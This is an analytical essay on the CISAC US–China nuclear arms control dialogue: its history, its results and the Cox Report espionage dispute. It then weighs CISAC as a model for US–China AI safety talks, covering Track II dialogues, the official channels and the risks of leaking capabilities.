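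Hecker visited the weapons academy in Mianyang in October 1994 as Hu Side's guest. That week, the academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur, in the far north-west, to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead. Hecker did not know about it at the time. He now relies on a 2025 history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who counts seven Chinese tests from 1992 to 1996, a period when the United States, Russia and Britain had all stopped testing.

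The 1986 decision came before Panofsky's first approach, so the talks did not cause it. They may have contributed to the 1992 test series. Wang writes that Zhu and his colleagues used their knowledge of international arms control to advise on both making and limiting weapons, and they gained some of that knowledge at the meetings with CISAC. The tests probably also made the treaty acceptable to the people it would constrain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on suspected nuclear espionage, some in the United States suspected that China stopped testing because it had met its goals for new weapons or could now simulate explosions. If so, the talks may have helped China both to finish its testing and then to join the treaty.

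China has not completed the step that Garwin praised. It had not ratified the treaty by September 2023, as the Arms Control Association (2023) complained to a conference of the treaty's members. The United States has not ratified it either. American officials have recently accused China of conducting very small tests since 1996, but Hecker treats the accusation as unconfirmed.

### Specialists and glossaries

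The results that outsiders can check are more modest. Zhu helped make arms control physics a branch of applied physics in China and started training students in it. Huang Zuwei, the missile specialist at the October 1988 meeting, helped start arms control studies among China's aerospace experts. Du's 1996 book on the technical foundations of nuclear arms control became a textbook at the institute that works on warhead design. Zou Yunhua, Zhu's assistant, worked for a time with Panofsky at Stanford's accelerator laboratory. Wang notes that Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint*, a history of China's nonproliferation policy, partly credits CISAC with training such people.

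American foundations also deserve some credit. Kulacki (2014) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today* that in the 1990s Ford, Carnegie, MacArthur and Ploughshares paid for a small group from the Chinese weapons laboratories to study arms control. These specialists rose through the bureaucracy and later continued the work with their own funds. Zhu had declined to seek foreign foundation money for Chinese arms control research, so the foundations may have dealt with individuals rather than his group. CISAC probably mattered more to senior people and the foundations more to their juniors, though nobody seems to have tried to separate the two effects.

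By 2014 the field had plenty of young recruits. At a conference in Hangzhou that year, Chinese and American experts presented early work on tracking a country's warheads without revealing their design. But most of the technical work in the Chinese laboratories was still part-time.

The most tangible joint product is a glossary of about 1,000 terms, compiled by CISAC and its Chinese counterpart, the CSGAC. Negotiators can agree on a sentence and later find that it means different things in the two languages. Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) gives "nuclear deterrence" and "nuclear explosion" as examples of terms that need exact definitions. The National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) describes the work as building on twenty years of joint discussions. The glossary was a rare exception to the rule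 against joint publications, and a safe one, because definitions commit neither government to a policy.

The National Academies say that the glossary led to an official one, which the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented to the NPT review conference in 2015. The Academies are describing their own success, but the subject, the order of events and the Chinese involvement are all consistent with their claim. This is the best-supported case of the Chinese dialogue leading to government action, though it is a small result for two decades of talks. The National Academies' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* page lists a second glossary, on cybersecurity terms, as "in progress".

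### The lab-to-lab programme

Garwin also credited the talks with the first meeting between Chinese and American nuclear laboratory and forensic experts. Wang thinks this at least indirectly helped start the lab-to-lab programme, in which the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on arms control technology and the security of nuclear material.

Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, gives an account of the programme's origins in which CISAC plays no part. In 1964 Yang Fujia and Ray Nix, later a Los Alamos physicist, were research fellows together in Copenhagen. Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978. He arranged for Harold Agnew, who had led the laboratory until 1979, to walk through the tunnels at the Lop Nur test site in 1982. More visits followed in both directions. In 1994 Hecker went to China and drafted a proposal for the Department of Energy, and the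 State Department approved the contacts that July.

Hecker is crediting his own laboratory, but he gives names, dates and documents, which Garwin's claim lacks. Garwin may have been thinking of a later meeting, because Hecker describes Chinese interest in nuclear forensics, the tracing of nuclear material to its source, only in connection with work he began in 2004. CISAC probably contributed familiarity, since Hecker's Chinese partners in 1994 included Hu and Du, who had by then been discussing arms control with Americans for six years.

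The programme was small and closely supervised. It employed the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories, according to Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) in *The Cox Committee Report*. Officials from the White House and several agencies approved every topic. American delegations brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if some members knew Chinese, and counterintelligence officers questioned them when they came home. In the summer of 1998, the two sides demonstrated a working system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at a civilian institute near Beijing. They next planned to work with the institute that had run China's nuclear tests to study how to detect such tests from seismic signals.

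Hecker found the supervision stifling. He had wanted broad scientific cooperation to build trust before the laboratories took up sensitive subjects such as warhead safety. Washington allowed only a short list of topics, and Los Alamos lost touch with many of the weapons scientists it had got to know.

### The Cox Report

In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads and suggesting that the exchanges between laboratories had given China access to secrets. China denied stealing anything. All nine committee members approved the report, but two of the four Democrats criticised its reliance on worst-case assumptions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*.

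The rebuttal by Johnston and his colleagues came from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, which is also abbreviated CISAC. Its contributors had a stake in the dispute. Michael May, who edited it, and Panofsky, who wrote the chapter on warheads, had both taken part in the October 1988 talks with the Chinese. Marco Di Capua, who wrote the chapter on the lab-to-lab programme, worked at Livermore and had co-written one of the programme's publications.

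Their position on the exchanges was well founded, since the Cox committee had offered no evidence that the programme leaked secrets. The committee had begun examining nuclear espionage only in its last two months, and its report devoted about 35 of roughly 900 pages to the subject. The report also wrongly stated that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb.

The charge of espionage was harder to dismiss, because American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. They saw no effect yet on the forces China had deployed. Scientific visits also posed a real risk. The Congressional Research Service describes the case of Peter Lee, an American physicist who admitted giving classified information to Chinese nuclear scientists on a trip in 1985. None of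 the cases the Service lists arose from CISAC's meetings.

China started to withdraw from the lab-to-lab programme in February 1999, after the report's main conclusions had come out, and broke off all contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years. In 2004 Hu told Hecker he wanted to resume, but General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons work, first required a letter from the Department of Energy stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the Obama administration did not sign such a letter either. Hu explained that the accusations had humiliated China's weapons pioneers, because even some of their friends and relatives believed the designs were copied.

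Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes recovered. But the Americans lost insight into the weapons complex, and early discussions of warhead safety and test-ban verification ended. The Chinese academy kept working with Russia's weapons laboratories and meeting with CISAC. The CISAC talks probably survived because neither government had to endorse them.

### The "how", the "what" and the growth of the arsenal

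In his July 2026 account, Hecker argues that the Chinese were less interested in learning about particular weapons from their American contacts than in learning how Americans attract good scientists, check computer models against experiments and run a weapons laboratory. A good institution keeps producing new designs, so it stays useful longer than a stolen design, which soon goes out of date. He points out that the Chinese academy now has its own graduate school, with more than 1,200 students in 2021, and that it appears to have copied the American approach of maintaining warheads through science instead of nuclear test explosions.

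In May 1988 the Chinese asked Panofsky who paid for CISAC and whether the government listened to it, which fits Hecker's view. But he reached that view in hindsight, after decades of promoting cooperation, and the intelligence findings show that China also acquired some of the "what". If he is right about the "how", contact with Americans strengthened China's weapons laboratories as well as its arms control community.

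China's arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads to perhaps 600, and unofficial talks gave little warning of this. At the Hangzhou conference in 2014, Kulacki heard no hint of a change in policy, and Chinese strategists seemed content with a force far smaller than the American one. The main Chinese organiser was the institute that had supplied Hu and Du to the CISAC talks, but its specialists may not have known a buildup was coming, or may not have been free to say. But Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, reports that by July 2025 Chinese participants in another Track II dialogue described the existing arsenal as too small even for minimum deterrence, which means having just enough weapons to deter an attack.

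This is strong evidence against any claim that the CISAC talks produced lasting restraint, but it doesn't show that the Chinese ignored what they heard there. Panofsky had told them in 1988 that the ABM Treaty protected their small deterrent. The United States left that treaty in 2002, and the Chinese speakers at Hangzhou said China was modernising its missiles partly to get through American defences.

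### Why the talks' influence is hard to prove

American archives hold Panofsky's diaries, a transcript of the May 1988 meeting and May's report on the October meeting, so historians can follow in some detail what the Americans said and heard. They cannot trace what the Chinese government did with the discussions, because China restricts access to its archives and the two sides agreed not to publish reports. For the Chinese side, Wang had to use biographies, interviews given decades later and essays written in Zhu's memory. The memorial essays may overstate the meetings' influence.

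Wang's best general argument is that both sides valued the talks enough to continue them for thirty years. But each side could have valued them for what it learned about the other, without changing its own policy. In a 2020 review that Hecker summarises, Brad Roberts of Livermore similarly found that US–China Track 1.5 nuclear dialogues had improved understanding of doctrine and terminology, but had not produced sustained changes in policy or reduced mistrust much.

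Access to leaders does not guarantee influence either. Hecker briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on North Korea's nuclear programme, but he says his assessments had little effect on policy. He could at least see what his government did next. The influence of the Chinese talks is harder to judge because historians cannot see the most useful evidence, which would be the advice Zhu gave his superiors after the meetings and the papers behind the 1996 decision on peaceful explosions.

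## CISAC as a model for US–China talks on AI safety

Many people have called for unofficial US–China talks on AI, but few, if any, have explicitly proposed copying CISAC. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie and Kania argued that the United States, China and Russia should be more open with each other about military AI and reduce the risk of accidents. The brief's introduction does not mention CISAC, and neither does a related op-ed from CSET.

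These texts cite other Cold War precedents. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, Gupta (2020) points to the joint Apollo–Soyuz space flight and the Open Skies treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft observe their territory. The op-ed cites the United States' Cold War offer to share permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

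The talks CSET wants would nevertheless be similar to CISAC's. Participants would start with common definitions, then discuss concrete problems, such as how to test AI systems and how to supervise them as they grow more complex. Gupta adds that the meetings should become routine and have close links to official talks.

Pugwash has had more influence than CISAC on the AI field. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) chose Pugwash as their main nuclear case, partly because so much has been written about it. They listed US–China nuclear talks among the cases they had not used. They conceded that few Chinese scientists took part in Pugwash, but thought that the Cold War Soviet Union might be a better guide to today's China than Cold War China is. That is a reasonable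 argument for studying talks with the Soviet Union, but it doesn't favour Pugwash over CISAC, which held talks with both countries.

CISAC does not seem to have taken up AI, and there is no public sign of a session on it. The subject may well have come up, though, since the military cyber specialists in its Chinese dialogue would have reason to raise it.

### The unofficial talks on AI

The nearest thing to CISAC in AI is a Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. According to Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, it was started by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general. It first met in October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues,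 2026) reports that the two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026. They have met in neutral countries, with private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes an early result, an understanding that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But in June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, disclosed that Beijing did not accept the American policy restricting AI in nuclear use, according to The Washington Times (2024). Five months later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

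This sequence is the best evidence that unofficial AI talks have influenced policy, but as with most of the claims made for CISAC, the causal link is unproven. American officials were also pressing Beijing on the same point, and nobody has shown how the idea passed from the Track II meetings to Xi. The talks may have made the commitment more familiar to Chinese officials without being the reason they accepted it.

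The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists rather than foreign policy specialists. Its listed participants include researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists publicly called AI safety a "global public good". CISAC would not have issued such a statement, so in this respect IDAIS is closer to Pugwash. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the IAPS guide, now directs the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the dialogues.

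Other channels cover narrower or broader ground. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe an effort to find common cause on loss of control, the danger that people will be unable to restrain an advanced AI system. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came from the eighth round of a dialogue that includes people from industry as well as former officials and academics. An AI version of CISAC would therefore have many rivals, whereas Panofsky had few in 1988.

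### The official talks

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. PBS's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024) called it an opening exchange of views. According to China-US Focus, it ended without decisions or a joint statement. The Lima statement followed in November, but the governments did not agree to start a new dialogue until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

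That dialogue began in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Xi made a state visit to the United States. The two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the dialogue would include sharing methods of testing AI and a direct line for warnings of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

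Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, although "involved" is looser than "control". Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Since the dialogue grew out of trade talks, a quarrel over chips could easily disrupt it.

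### How CISAC's working parts compare

CISAC needed a Chinese partner with both technical knowledge and access to leaders, and found one in Zhu Guangya. It is hard to name anyone in AI who has both. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination.

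Several Chinese bodies do the relevant work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identifies five that could work with the government institutes that test AI models in the United States and Britain, including a think tank inside the industry ministry, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a committee on national standards. The Carnegie Endowment has since described an AI safety institute that Chinese experts set up themselves. Brookings and Tsinghua are well matched as foreign policy institutions, but neither builds frontier AI, so their dialogue lacks the technical half of what CISAC had.

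The AI talks differ most from CISAC in whether participants have built the technology they discuss. In 1988 Michael May and Hu Side, who had both designed warheads, could discuss test limits from that experience. The leader of the Brookings delegation in January 2025 was a former undersecretary of defense (Brookings 2025). Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua participant, writes that think tanks, scholars and retired military officers can continue the discussions. These people are well suited to questions about nuclear command or crisis management, but less able to judge whether a particular test would reveal that a model is dangerous.

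After the Geneva meeting, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun 2024) called for scientists and companies to join the talks. IDAIS already brings in scientists, but companies are harder to include. Weapons designers worked for laboratories that answered to one government, whereas knowledge of frontier AI is mostly held by competing companies. An employee of one company cannot speak for its rivals and may hesitate to speak frankly in front of them. American companies also have a commercial interest in what participants say about Chinese companies.

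The IAPS guide suggests that organisers might exclude researchers who work directly on advancing frontier capabilities, unless they would add much. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also exclude the people who most resemble Garwin and Hu. Organisers could instead recruit people who know the technology well but have left the companies, or who test models for governments. CISAC similarly aimed to create a cadre of independent experts, which was one of its three tasks according to *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*. In AI, such experts would need regular access to new models, because their knowledge would go out of date much faster than a warhead designer's.

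**Trust from earlier joint research.** American and Chinese AI researchers often write papers together, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines that cooperation as a case study. But a shared paper is unlikely to give two university researchers the access that Panofsky had. He had advised the Chinese government on a project it cared about, and his friend T. D. Lee could get Zhu to come to lunch. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites permissive action links as a case where earlier contact between specialists was valuable, which suggests that organisers should start with people who already know each other.

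**Privacy, with governments informed.** The AI dialogues are mostly private, and the IAPS guide recommends the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. But the dialogues publish more than CISAC did. Members of both Brookings–Tsinghua delegations contributed to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, and the digital economy dialogue issues an agreed text with a list of its members. Publication helps outsiders judge the talks but gives participants a reason to protect their positions.

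CISAC also kept officials informed, which the AI dialogues seem to do less well on the American side. According to CSET's 2020 op-ed, no single US government office seemed to track such talks, so Washington might not know where they connected with official ones. Former officials can brief their successors, but a Biden appointee leading a dialogue may have found this harder after Trump returned to office. The IAPS guide says to expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than the Americans, as they did in the CISAC talks.

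US–China AI talks have reproduced CISAC's work on shared vocabulary more fully than any other part of its model, whether or not anyone had CISAC in mind. A Brookings–Tsinghua working group took about five years to produce a glossary of 25 terms, which China Daily reported on in August 2024. CISAC's glossary took far more time, but it is much longer. The two sides have now published three reports on terminology. They still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence, which matters because any limit on autonomous weapons would need a definition of autonomy.

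Official talks also have a vocabulary problem. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's bulletin on the same visit refers to AI. The difference is harmless if both governments mean the same thing, but an incident channel for "superintelligence" might cover far fewer events than one for AI. A small group of specialists could resolve the ambiguity before an incident occurs.

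**Control of sensitive information.** Nuclear weapons scientists had worked for decades under formal secrecy rules, so they knew fairly clearly what they could not discuss. No equivalent rules cover the whole field of AI. Some of what AI researchers know is public, some is a trade secret, and some may matter to national security even though nobody has classified it. The lab-to-lab programme used official lists of approved topics for sensitive subjects, which Hecker found stifling. Organisers of AI talks would have to draw up their own lists, and participants would have to use their own judgement in the many cases the lists did not settle.

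### Would talks leak capabilities?

The most practical objection to unofficial AI talks is that participants might leak sensitive information. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes proliferation, which means spreading knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities, from unintended disclosure of how capable a country's or a developer's systems already are. To avoid both, IAPS recommends subjects such as the lessons developers have learned from assessing risks before release, testing what models can do and hiring outside auditors.

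Guest and colleagues add that talks probably have little effect on proliferation, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it. This argument is persuasive for academics but less so for company staff, whose employers often stop them from publishing. For company staff, Guest and colleagues suggest rules against sharing technical specifics and careful vetting of participants.

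The nuclear record suggests a risk in IAPS's advice. Hecker concluded that the Chinese most wanted to learn from Americans how to run a good weapons laboratory, and some of IAPS's safer topics are also about how to run a laboratory. A Chinese developer that learned to test its models better might build better models. Imbrie and Kania acknowledge a similar risk in military AI, where safety research could help a rival deploy reliable systems sooner. The usual reply is that safer Chinese systems would make Americans safer too, which was the reasoning behind the offer of permissive action links. This reply seems right for testing and auditing, since an accident with a powerful Chinese model could harm people far outside China.

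Disclosure involves a different trade-off. A dialogue that prevented it entirely would be safe but not very informative, and learning about the other side is one of the main reasons to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could see that as a reason to stay away. Hu Side's 1988 remarks on test limits were a disclosure of this kind and among the most useful things the Americans heard.

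### Would talks lead to one-sided limits?

Some critics fear that American companies would follow restraints that emerged from talks while Chinese companies ignored them. CSET accepts that sharing safety ideas could be one-sided or open to exploitation, and suggests using early exchanges to find out whether it is. Many Chinese fear instead that talks would put China at a disadvantage. According to ChinaTalk, China may see proposed deals on AI as a covert way to contain its rise, and its drive for nuclear parity suggests that it does not want to negotiate while it is behind.

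CISAC's format offers some protection against both fears, because its participants had no agreement to sign and could not commit their governments. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that even the official dialogue be a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms control negotiation. The dialogue would exclude export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models, which would keep it away from the subjects where each side most suspects the other.

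Unofficial talks, however, cannot restrain anyone who does not want to be restrained. China's nuclear arsenal grew while CISAC's dialogue continued. If the danger from frontier AI requires enforceable limits on what companies build, governments would still have to negotiate those limits, though unofficial talks can help specialists work out what to limit and how to check compliance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies ways of verifying claims about AI systems as a promising subject for joint research. Soviet and American physicists worked on a similar problem in the 1980s.

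### Are unofficial talks still needed?

In 2024 the organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could argue that they were filling a gap. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told China Daily that "the government may not be ready to discuss this very directly right now". That argument is weaker now that Trump and Xi have discussed AI at three meetings in a year and their officials have their own dialogue. A private committee could also help design an incident channel, but only officials could run it. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing official mechanism that draws on the two countries' regular military talks about safety at sea.

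However, the official talks have been irregular and not very technical. More than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the next official dialogue, while the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings continued. MacCarthy and Schonander link the stalling of the Geneva talks to a mismatch between political and technical participants, and want both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts. Panofsky had come to a similar view after frustrating talks in Geneva in 1959. CISAC kept meeting the Soviets throughout the official negotiations of the 1980s because its members could explore positions that delegates could not.

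An unofficial AI dialogue could be useful in the same way if it stayed ahead of the official agenda. Sun suggests, for example, that the two countries could extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. Track II participants, in Sun's proposal, could start by working out which ones to include. The Shenzhen agreement makes that work more urgent, because "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on.
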